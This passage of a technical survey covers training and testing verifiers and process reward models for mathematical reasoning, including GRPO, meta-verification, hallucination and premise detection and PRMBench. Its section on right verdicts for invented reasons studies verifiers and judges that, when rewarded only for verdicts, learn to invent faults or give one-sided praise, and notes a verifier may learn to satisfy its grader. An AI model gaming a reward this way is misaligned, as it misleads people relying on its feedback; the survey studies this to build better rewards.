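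*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier that sees the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the step's label and 0 otherwise. The labels again come from Monte Carlo estimates, with 16 continuations per step.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several checks of the same step. Xiong and colleagues used four. If check i gets reward r, its advantage is

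$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes checks with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all four verdicts agree, their rewards are equal and the verifier learns nothing from that step. This brought early runs to a halt after about 200 training steps, until Xiong and colleagues changed a setting to keep the checks more varied.

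They then removed one component at a time. The scores are average balanced F1 on ProcessBench, and the base models are Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Written reasoning | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step classifier, ordinary fine-tuning | No | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered checks | Yes | 23.1 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 36.2 | 60.5 |

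For the larger model, switching to reinforcement learning added 12.2 points and written reasoning added another 12.6. For the smaller model, the gains were 10.2 and 1.9 points. Written reasoning seems to help a verifier only if its base model reasons well enough.

Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from balanced training data. Xiong and colleagues trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, and without this balance the larger verifier's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because it accepted too many steps. They describe balancing the data only for reinforcement learning, so the ordinary classifiers may not have had the same advantage.

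Fine-tuning on filtered checks did not improve StepWiser's small model, although it worked well for ThinkPRM. The difference is probably due largely to the base models. ThinkPRM's could already reason at length, so a thousand examples were enough to direct that ability towards checking. StepWiser's were ordinary instruction-following models, and its labels were also noisier than the human ones.

The labelling took about 14 days on eight GPUs for the larger model, and the reinforcement learning took another five. The best StepWiser verifier, which used a slightly different labelling rule, scored 61.9. GenPRM scored higher with ordinary fine-tuning, but it started from a stronger base model, so its higher score does not show that imitation is the better method.

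### Right verdicts for invented reasons

A reward based only on the verdict does not depend on how the verifier reached it. Suppose a verifier writes three checks of step 2 of the cosine solution, a step the experts marked as wrong. The checks below are invented, and their advantages are calculated with the GRPO formula.

| Reason given | Verdict | Reward for verdict | Advantage | Reward for verdict and reason | Advantage |
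|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula should be cos(360° − θ), so a minus sign is missing | Wrong | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | +1.41 |
| 568 − 360 is 218, so the angle is wrong | Wrong | 1 | +0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Symmetry about 180° justifies the formula | Correct | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |

The second check reports a nonexistent arithmetic mistake, since 568 − 360 is 208. If training rewards only the verdict, it encourages this check as much as the first. A verifier that learns to invent mistakes will give useless feedback to anyone trying to fix the solution, and it may reject sound steps elsewhere. Rewarding correct reasons as well would discourage this.

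Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found this problem in judges that choose the better of two replies. They collected people's reasons for their choices and measured what share of them a judge also gave. In one example, a user wanted adverts of under 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the same reply as the human experts. The experts had four reasons, including that the other reply broke the length limit and left out the product's name. Of these, o3 gave three, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised the chosen reply's emoji and its heading, which said the adverts were under 100 characters.

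Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict made a judge's reasons worse. The judge gave 25% of the human reasons before training and 21% after. The share of its reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the human reasons, the judge gave 37% of them and the one-sided praise almost disappeared. The combined reward also improved verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained with it averaged 82.9% correct over two tests, compared with 76.8% for one trained on verdicts alone.

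Wang and colleagues call right verdicts reached for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their experiments do not show intent to deceive. Their measure also gives no credit for a good reason that the annotators left out. They tested preferences between replies, where a model can exploit many superficial cues.

In step checking, an invented fault earns a reward only if it falls on the right step, so this kind of luck is rarer. Khalifa and colleagues have some evidence that step labels help. They filtered training checks for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier either by requiring every step verdict to match its label or by comparing only the last verdict with the final answer. The looser rule kept 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the verifier trained on them was much worse at guiding a solver's search. Even the strict rule does not examine the reasons given for the verdicts, and they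 acknowledge that some bad checks may have passed.

#### A verifier for the verifier

The risk is greater when one score covers a whole proof, because almost any invented fault will justify a low score. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) and the one trained on the Open Proof Corpus both score proofs this way. The DeepSeek verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Its reward was at first 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's, provided that it followed the required format. It could therefore get full reward on a flawed proof by guessing the score correctly and making up the faults.

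Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a second verifier to predict those grades. The second verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward for the first verifier is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where the last factor is the second verifier's grade. The product is high only if both the score and the reasons are good.

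With this reward, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Measuring only the accuracy of the scores would therefore not have shown the improvement. However, the second verifier both supplied the reward and measured the result, so part of the rise may come from the first verifier learning to write what the second accepts.

Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to replace human labels. For each new proof, the first verifier writes many analyses. The second verifier then makes several checks of each analysis that reports a fault, and a majority vote decides whether that analysis is valid. A proof gets a low label if enough analyses with the lowest score pass this check, and a label of 1 if no reported fault does. Unclear cases go to a person or are discarded. In the last two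 rounds of training, all the labels came from this process. The process still depends on at least one analysis finding the real fault, so a proof will be wrongly labeled 1 if the first verifier always misses its error.

### Model size, data and thinking time

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. At every size, judges that reasoned first were more accurate than those that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the others with ordinary fine-tuning, so the difference is not due to reasoning alone.

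Accuracy, measured as agreement with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, depended heavily on the training method. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 60.0% when prompted, 64.7% after fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. In another run, accuracy rose slowly at first, from 59.7% to 64.5% in the first 100 training steps, and reached 82.3% after 300. Voting over 5 or 16 runs brought only modest further gains. Raychev and colleagues did not vary how long each judge reasoned.

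Higher accuracy did not make these judges better at supplying rewards for training a story-writing model. The judges that answered immediately produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, as rated by the 32-billion-parameter judge. A partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also gave better results than a later, more accurate version.

Choosing between stories is far from checking maths, but the GenPRM experiments give comparable figures for step checking:

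| GenPRM size | One run | Vote over eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Most of the benefit of a larger verifier comes below 7 billion parameters. Eight runs of the 7-billion-parameter verifier beat one run of the largest, though they take about 1.75 times the computation if the checks are equally long.

More data had a smaller effect. The 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 71.7 when trained on a quarter of the GenPRM data, 74.5 on half and 75.2 on all of it. When Khalifa and colleagues increased ThinkPRM's training data from 1,000 to 65,000 checks, it became better at choosing between maths solutions but somewhat worse on tasks outside maths.

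The value of extra thinking time varies more. A vote over eight runs added 5.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM and only about 2 for StepWiser. Xiong and colleagues suggest that voting helps little when each verdict is just correct or incorrect. But GenPRM's verdicts are also binary, so this can't be the whole explanation. For ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues compared several independent checks with one check that the verifier keeps revising, using the same total number of tokens. They found little difference, though independent checks did slightly better in some cases.

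## Detecting hallucinated and misread content

Extra thinking time helps a verifier only if it has the information needed to detect the error. It can detect an arithmetic slip from the step alone, but it needs the problem text to detect a misreading, and it needs relevant knowledge or a way to look up the facts to detect a false claim about the world.

Take a short problem. Rope costs £4 a yard, and Mia buys 18 feet of it with a voucher for £5 off the total. How much does she pay? A correct solution has four steps:

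- Step 0: a yard is 3 feet.
- Step 1: 18 ÷ 3 = 6, so Mia buys 6 yards.
- Step 2: 6 × 4 = 24, so the rope costs £24.
- Step 3: 24 − 5 = 19, so Mia pays £19.

Each row below alters one of these steps.

| Error | Altered step | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Step 3: the voucher takes 5% off, and 24 × 0.95 = 22.80 | The problem text |
| Contradiction | Step 2: Mia buys 5 yards, and 5 × 4 = 20 | Step 1 |
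| Calculation | Step 2: 6 × 4 = 26 | Redoing the sum |
| False fact | Step 0: a yard is 2 feet | Knowing the units |
| Invented fact | Step 3: the 10% rope tax applies, and 24 × 1.1 = 26.40 | Knowing that there is no such tax |

A program that redoes the arithmetic would catch the calculation error and pass the other four.

### Wrong solutions with true equations

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, measured how often wrong solutions pass a check of their equations. Llama-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023, attempted the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and a computer algebra system checked every equation it wrote. The system found no false equation in 67.1% of the wrong solutions.

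Hegde's rules for sorting the failures put 23.8% down to a wrong plan, 23.7% to a misread question and only 12.7% to a calculation error within a good plan. (Wrong plans and misreadings add up to 47.5%, so the 67.1% must include other failures too, such as solutions that broke off early.)

In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which brings in $18. Llama wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, but nothing in the problem calls for multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten.

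Hegde also trained a detector on signs of internal consistency, such as whether each number comes from the problem or from an earlier step. It did not flag the egg solution. On the problems used to compare detection methods, it flagged 12% of the wrong plans and 18.3% of the correct solutions, so for this kind of error a flag was evidence that the solution was correct.

A different test did better. It turns the written solution into a small program, changes one number in the problem, and compares the program's output with the model's own answer to the changed problem. With eggs at $5 instead of $2, the program gave 205, but Llama answered 450. The mismatch suggests the written steps don't describe a method the model reliably follows. The test flagged 81.4% of wrong plans and misreadings, but also 45.5% of correct solutions, largely because Llama got most of the changed problems wrong too.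 It also can't catch a misreading that the model repeats every time.

The title of Hegde's paper refers to what happens after a flag. Suppose the model tries each flagged problem again. If R is the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry repairs, and D the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils, retrying helps overall only if

$$\text{precision} > \frac{D}{R+D}$$

where precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Hegde measured R = 12.3% and D = 74.6%, so the threshold was 85.9%. The consistency detector reached 87.6%, which gained 8 problems out of 1,319. By Hegde's estimate, a perfect detector with the same number of retries would gain about 66. A stronger solver would have different values of R and D, and might benefit much more from good detection.

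### Scoring a solution without the problem

Stronger models also misread problems. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that more recent models often ignore conditions in the problem, misinterpret them or add new ones. Their most frequent specific error category is applying an unsuitable theorem, which may also come from overlooking a condition.

A detector can catch these errors only if it compares the solution with the problem. Some trained scorers seem to do little of this. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement and found that reward models gave almost the same scores as before. Changing numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning affected the scores much more. A scorer of this sort might well approve the 5% voucher, since the step follows smoothly from the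 one before. (Solutions often restate much of the problem, so removing the statement doesn't remove all the information in it.)

Prompted judges also have trouble detecting missing conditions. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that these were the hardest errors for nearly every detector. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located 22% of them, and four judges with a detailed prompt located 34% to 50%.

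### One classifier for each type of error

FG-PRM, from October 2024, is the most direct early comparison by error type. Li and colleagues divided errors into six types. A context inconsistency misstates something in the problem, an instruction inconsistency ignores what the user asked for (for example, by giving a decimal instead of a fraction), and a logical inconsistency contradicts an earlier step. The other three types are calculation errors, factual inconsistencies, and fabrications, such as a population figure for Atlantis.

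Li and colleagues made their training data by putting errors into correct solutions:

1. They took 700 training problems and 100 test problems from each of GSM8K and MATH, with correct solutions.
2. A language model checked whether a given step could carry a given type of error. A step that contains only numbers, for example, has no real-world fact to falsify.
3. Llama-3-70B then wrote a step with that error, following instructions for the type and two examples. This produced 12,000 examples for each dataset.

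They then trained six step classifiers, one per type. A single classifier for all six types had a lower average F1 (0.450 versus 0.499). It tended to predict "no error" because each type appeared in only a sixth of the examples and in few of the steps.

The baselines were prompted GPT-3.5, prompted Claude 3 Haiku, and a PRM trained on step labels without error types. The table shows results on the synthetic MATH examples. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall that Li and colleagues published, so it isn't comparable with balanced F1. Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags.

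| Error type | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | Ordinary PRM | FG-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 42.1 | 46.5 | 40.4 | 48.9 |
| Logic | 53.8 | 39.8 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
| Instruction | 45.5 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 54.4 |
| Calculation | 47.5 | 28.5 | 40.5 | 47.0 |
| Factual | 44.2 | 38.4 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Fabrication | 90.5 | 97.1 | 56.8 | 61.1 |
| Average | 53.9 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 51.6 |

FG-PRM beat both judges on context, logic and instruction errors. Li and colleagues also report a win on calculation errors, but these figures put it level with GPT-3.5. (The averages in their own F1 table are slightly lower, with the three main detectors in the same order.)

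GPT-3.5 has the higher average only because of its score on fabrications. Without them, FG-PRM would lead by 49.7 to 46.6. Li and colleagues attribute the judges' advantage on factual errors and fabrications to their larger size and wider knowledge of facts. If that were the reason, the judges should also have a clear lead on factual errors, but GPT-3.5 led by only about one point and Claude was behind. The fabrications may instead have been easy to notice. The instructions to Llama suggested inventions such as a "Grand Treaty of Lisbon" of 1875, which would look odd in an algebra problem.

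A second test used errors that GPT-3.5 made naturally while solving MATH problems. People labelled the steps until they had 50 responses for each error type. FG-PRM again did better than GPT-3.5 on context and logic errors, about the same on instruction and calculation errors, and slightly worse on factual errors and fabrications. GPT-3.5 again had the higher average, even though it was judging its own solutions. The small differences are weak evidence because there were so few responses per type.

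Li and colleagues also used the six classifiers together to choose among 64 solutions to each problem. Leaving out the calculation classifier lowered accuracy the most, by 4 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH, while leaving out the instruction classifier lowered it by 1 and 2 points. So the types on which FG-PRM had the clearest lead as a detector weren't the ones that mattered most for choosing a correct solution.

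### Newer judges

FG-PRM's wins over GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are weak evidence of how specialists compare with current judges, because both models are long superseded. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent test by error type. It compares OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The 9,852 items are mostly whole responses, with some step-by-step reasoning. Scores are balanced accuracy.

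| Error type | Best decision model | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | 78.9 | 81.6 |
| Invented or unsupported fact | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Conflict with a supplied source | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Contradiction within the response | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Ignored instruction | 71.1 | 78.9 |

This comparison differs from the FG-PRM experiment because Liu and colleagues did not train any of the models for these tasks, and they told gpt-6-sol not to explain its verdicts. Choosing the best of five decision models after seeing the results also inflates the scores in that column. Still, the general model's biggest leads were on instructions and contradictions, two of the types on which FG-PRM had beaten its prompted judges. This is some reason to doubt that FG-PRM would still have that advantage over a current general model.

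Contradictions between reasoning steps seem especially hard for the decision models to detect. One of them, *jev*, missed 49% of contradictions in ordinary documents and 81% in step-by-step reasoning.

The tie on conflicts with a source hides opposite habits. Perplexity Decider, the best decision model there, missed 31.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean responses. For gpt-6-sol, the figures were 5.9% and 28.8%. Perplexity Decider would suit someone who can't afford many false alarms, and gpt-6-sol someone who can't afford misses. (Cost matters as well, since gpt-6-sol was between 120 and 210 times as expensive, depending on the error type.)

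Liu and colleagues tested six judges on factual errors from two sources. In one, GPT-4o had inserted the errors, and all six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on false facts. In the other, people had marked errors that models made on their own, and there was no consistent gap between the two types. This supports the suspicion that the fabrications in FG-PRM's synthetic test were unusually easy to spot.

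### Naming the error before scoring the step

FG-PRM uses error types to define what each classifier detects, while PathFinder-PRM, the step classifier in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), predicts them as an intermediate result. It processes each step twice. The first pass predicts whether the step has a maths error, such as a bad calculation or an invalid inference, and whether it has a consistency error, meaning a conflict with the problem or an earlier step. It predicts both labels at once so that neither influences the other. The second pass uses both labels and the step to produce the final score.

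In the rope problem, 6 × 4 = 26 is a maths error, while the 5% voucher and the 5 yards are consistency errors. There is no separate label for false facts about the world.

Most of the roughly 400,000 training solutions come from PRM800K, whose human labels give no error type. Pala and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to identify what was wrong with each step that people had marked negative, and dropped the example if the model found no fault. They added about 55,000 solutions from a dataset with Monte Carlo labels and filtered them similarly.

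To test whether the error types helped, they trained simpler versions from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The scores are average balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

| Version | PRM800K only | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then a score | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| One general error label, then a score | – | 67.0 |
| Score only | 64.9 | 67.6 |

With all the data, naming the error type added about 2 points. With PRM800K alone, the whole two-pass design added only 0.3 points. A general error label did not help, so any benefit probably comes from separating the types. On PRMBench, a test of subtler faults, separating them added 0.4 points.

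Pala and colleagues emphasise a larger gain over the Qwen team's PRM800K classifier, which has the same base model. They give the classifier's average as 58.5 instead of 56.5. But PathFinder-PRM's score-only version already reached 64.9, so most of the improvement must come from other differences in the data or training.

### Facts the model already knows

To check whether a false fact in a solution comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*) asked models about the same fact separately.

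Hu and colleagues gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one a reasoning model. When the final answer was wrong, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B located the hallucinated step and classified it as either conflicting with the context or stating a false fact. It turned each false fact into a standalone question, which the researchers put to the small model. In the rope problem, the question would be "How many feet are there in a yard?"

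In nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, the small model got the fact right when asked about it separately. Hu and colleagues conclude that the preceding reasoning had misled it. This evidence is limited because a single large model did all the sorting and may have phrased some questions in ways that hinted at the answer. The analysis also excluded solutions with correct answers.

If the result holds up, a detector can find many factual errors without outside knowledge. Hu and colleagues sample several solutions to the same problem and compare each step with the other solutions. Step k of solution i gets the score

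$$r_{i,k}=\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_j\,c_{i,k,j}$$

where c is 1 if solution j supports the step, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The weight α is larger for solutions with the right final answer. Suppose one of eight solutions claims that a yard is 2 feet and the other seven all say 3. The false step then gets seven contradictions and no support. The method fails if most of the solutions make the same mistake, and it needs an answer key for the weights.

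Detectors lack some facts, particularly in specialised subjects. The verifier in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can therefore search for evidence. It analyses the reasoning, writes a query, reads the medical documents it retrieves, and repeats these steps until it is ready to give a verdict.

A passage supplied with the question can also provide the facts, in which case a small detector's limited knowledge matters less. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) compares two models for checking sentences of reasoning against such a passage: HHEM-2.1, a small model trained to detect unsupported claims, and Qwen3-8B, a general model. The paper chooses HHEM-2.1 because a solver trained using its verdicts had good accuracy and made few unsupported claims.

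Factual labels also need a rule for repeated errors. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) counts a step as a factual error if at least one of its claims is false or lacks support in established knowledge, even if the step only repeats an earlier false claim. GPT assigned the labels given the correct answer, and two graduate students checked steps against medical and biological references. A detector trained to find only the first error would appear to miss many errors under this rule, although it might be working as trained.

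### Following an error through a long chain

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, handle repetition by giving each step two labels. The step label records whether the step itself introduces something false or unsupported. The prefix label records whether the reasoning so far rests on a hallucination. Here are both labels for the rope solution that starts with a false fact, with 1 meaning an error:

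| Step | Step label | Prefix label |
|---|---|---|
| 0: a yard is 2 feet | 1 | 1 |
| 1: 18 ÷ 2 = 9, so Mia buys 9 yards | 0 | 1 |
| 2: 9 × 4 = 36, so the rope costs £36 | 0 | 1 |
| 3: 36 − 5 = 31, so Mia pays £31 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike the prefix labels that Jia and colleagues use, these can return to 0 if the solver recovers.

The detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input instead of its text. It can output a prediction after every sentence while the solver is still writing, with almost no extra computation. However, it needs access to those hidden states, which most closed models don't provide.

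Each sentence counts as a step. The probe averages the hidden states of the sentence's tokens, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first, because later tokens reflect more of the sentence. A second probe predicts the prefix label from the same average and the first probe's score.

Lu and colleagues trained and tested the probes on more than 200,000 steps from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 labeled the steps, given whether the final answer was right, and experts reviewed a sample. The step probe's accuracy was 80.4% for Llama, 78.7% for Qwen and 92.7% for a DeepSeek reasoning model. But approving every step from the DeepSeek model would be 86.3% accurate.

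The probe caught over 80% of the hallucinated steps in the last third of Llama's chains, but only about a third of those in the first third. About three quarters of its flags were right throughout the chains. Early errors are the most useful to catch, since the rest of the solution may build on them.

The low early figure may be partly due to the threshold, which was 0.5 everywhere. AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random hallucinated step a higher score than a random sound one, doesn't depend on the threshold. It was about 0.89 in the first third of the chain and 0.82 in the last, so the probe distinguished hallucinated steps from sound ones better early in the chain than late. A lower threshold near the start would catch more of the early errors but also cause more false alarms.

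## Detecting irrelevant and missing premises

Every altered step in the rope problem contained something false, such as a wrong sum or an invented tax. An argument can also fail when all its statements are true, because it uses an irrelevant premise or leaves out one that the conclusion needs. Checking the statements one at a time won't reveal either problem, so a detector has to identify which earlier statements each step relies on.

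### A premise graph

Suppose the shop accepts Mia's £5 voucher only on orders over £20. A correct solution now has to check this condition. The solution below also includes an unnecessary remark.

| Step | Statement | Earlier steps it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 ÷ 3 = 6, so Mia buys 6 yards | none |
| 1 | 6 × 4 = 24, so the rope costs £24 | 0 |
| 2 | The rope is 216 inches long | none |
| 3 | 24 is more than 20, so the voucher is valid | 1 |
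| 4 | 24 − 5 = 19, so Mia pays £19 | 1 and 3 |

These links form a premise graph, with an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. The arrows run from 0 to 1, from 1 to 3 and 4, and from 3 to 4. The remark about inches in step 2 is true, and it is harmless because no arrow leaves that step.

Step 2 might instead read "checking again, 6 × 4 = 24", with step 3 taking its 24 from there. Step 2 now has an outgoing arrow, but it is redundant because step 1 had already supplied the figure.

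In a third version, step 2 is the remark about inches again, and step 3 is "216 is more than 20, so the voucher is valid". Both claims in step 3 are true, and the final answer is still £19. But the shop's condition is about pounds, so the length in inches can't support the conclusion. If Mia bought 12 feet, the rope would cost £16 and the voucher would not be valid. By the same argument, though, it would be valid, because 144 is also more than 20, and she would pay £11.

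Leaving out step 3 causes the same mistake with 12 feet of rope. Here the missing premise is that the voucher is valid, which must be true to justify subtracting £5.

### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is just enough to verify it. Let F be 1 if a step can be verified from a given set and 0 if it can't. The premises P of step s must then satisfy

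$$F(s_i \mid P_i)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad F(s_i \mid P_i\setminus\{s_j\})=0 \;\text{ for every } s_j\in P_i$$

The first condition means that the premises are sufficient, and the second that none of them can be dropped. (If a solution repeats itself, more than one set can qualify. In the version that repeats the sum, either step 1 or step 2 would do as the premise of step 3.)

They compared two ways of prompting a model to find the premises. One gives the model the whole solution so far and asks for all the premises of the next step. The other asks about each pair of steps separately, which takes 45 questions for a ten-step solution. The pairwise method cost more and was usually worse. It often included indirect premises, such as step 0 for step 3 in the table.

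With the first method, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. Of the steps it named as premises, about 86% on GSM8K and 69% on MATH were correct. Missing a premise is worse than adding an unneeded one, because the checker then lacks information it needs. Small models missed more premises, and Qwen2.5-7B found only 64% on GSM8K.

The same model then checks each step for mathematical errors in the step alone, and for logical errors given only the step's premises. Finally, a program follows the graph and marks any sound step with a faulty premise as an accumulation error. The baseline is a single question about each step, with the whole solution so far included in the prompt. The table shows the average percentage of steps that each judge classified correctly.

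| Judge | GSM8K, full context | GSM8K, premises only | MATH, full context | MATH, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

Much of this gain comes from accumulation errors. On flawed GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13% to 45% on accumulation errors and from 48% to 55% on original errors. A test limited to finding the first error would therefore show a smaller benefit. The premise method also uses roughly three questions per step instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

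The method also produces more false alarms. On MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%, and GPT-4o's from 99% to 92%. Better premises would probably not help much, since replacing the models' own premises with the reference premises changed the averages by less than 4 points. The reference premises came from OpenAI's o1-preview, and the researchers disagreed with 4 of the 71 premise annotations they checked.

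### Separate labels for relevance, support and logic

None of those judges had been trained for the task. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) did include a trained detector. The paper introduced REVEAL, a collection of 3,360 steps that three older language models wrote in answer to general-knowledge questions. People labelled whether each step was relevant to the question and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They then labelled whether a Wikipedia passage supported each fact and whether each inference followed from the earlier steps.

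Keeping these labels separate helps identify the kind of failure. In one example, a solution gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is valid, so the two steps get different labels.

An irrelevant step does not make a chain incorrect under REVEAL's rules. Annotators judged 98.6% of steps relevant. Jacovi and colleagues left out the scores for judging relevance because every model they tested on it labeled nearly all steps relevant.

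The results for the other labels depended heavily on what the trained model had learned. That model was an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, fine-tuned to judge entailment (whether one text establishes that another is true). The prompted models were each given up to eight worked examples. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts.

| Detector | Does the passage support the fact? | Does the inference follow? |
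|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on entailment | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion parameters | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The specialist beat a prompted model almost fifty times its size at matching facts to passages, a task close to the one it was trained on. It came last at judging inferences, scoring barely above the 44 points a model would get by approving every step. Its training examples contained simple factual claims, and the skill did not carry over to arguments with several premises. The prompted models are long out of date, so the table is better evidence of the limits of that training than of how well a current prompted model would do.

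An unsupported step can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. In most of those cases, the passage was relevant, but verifying the step required additional knowledge or reasoning. In effect, the detector lacked a premise that the solver may have had.

### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, tested irrelevant and missing premises on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Most items started as correct solutions from PRM800K, which GPT-4o rewrote to contain a particular fault. The faults fall under three headings:

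- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular arguments.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions, confident errors and rules from the wrong domain.
- Sensitivity covers missing prerequisites and subtle traps. It also includes correct alternative solutions, which a detector should accept.

The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for sound steps and one for faulty steps. Specialists and prompted judges scored nearly the same. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2, and the best judges, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking, scored 68.8. People scored 83.8 on a sample.

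Qwen's PRM and Gemini nearly tied, but they differ in what they detect. Qwen's PRM scored higher on soundness (73.9 to 71.8) and lower on simplicity (54.6 to 66.2). The next table gives the scores for redundancy and missing prerequisites, and the share of faulty steps that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Redundancy score | Redundant steps flagged | Prerequisite score | Faulty steps flagged |
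|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 3.5% | 57.6 | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 5.4% | 60.3 | 24.1% |
| ReasonEval-7B (a PRM) | 61.0 | 25.1% | 55.7 | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 70.4% | 62.5 | 34.7% |
| o1-mini | 65.6 | 41.5% | 61.8 | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 68.5 | 47.1% | 60.3 | 28.0% |
| People | 80.2 | – | 81.6 | – |

Approving every step would score about 46 on redundancy, so the Qwen PRMs barely detected it at all. GPT-4o flagged the most redundant steps, but it also flagged a third of the good ones in those solutions, which is why Gemini scored higher. (To save money, Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 items.)

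The Qwen models' result reflects their training labels more than their ability. A redundant step doesn't stop a solver from reaching the right answer, so Monte Carlo labeling usually marks it as correct. A judge that looks only for mistakes will also accept it. The prompted judges, by contrast, could check for whatever the prompt specified.

It's also debatable whether these redundant steps are faults. In one item, a solver converts lire to dollars by working out 1.50 ÷ 1,200 = 0.00125. GPT-4o's rewrite adds one line confirming this division and another double-checking the final multiplication, and the benchmark marks both as errors. Many teachers would praise a student for those checks. A detector that passes them has failed to find redundancy without overlooking a mistake.

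Missing prerequisites are a real flaw in an argument, and fine-tuned and prompted detectors were similarly good at finding them. Even GPT-4o flagged only about a third of the affected steps. In a companion test on biology, chemistry and physics, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) scored between 72.9 and 75.5 on missing prerequisites, well above the open models used as judges, none of which exceeded 52. The PRM's scores on redundancy were lower, between 42 and 45.

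#### Faults written by a model

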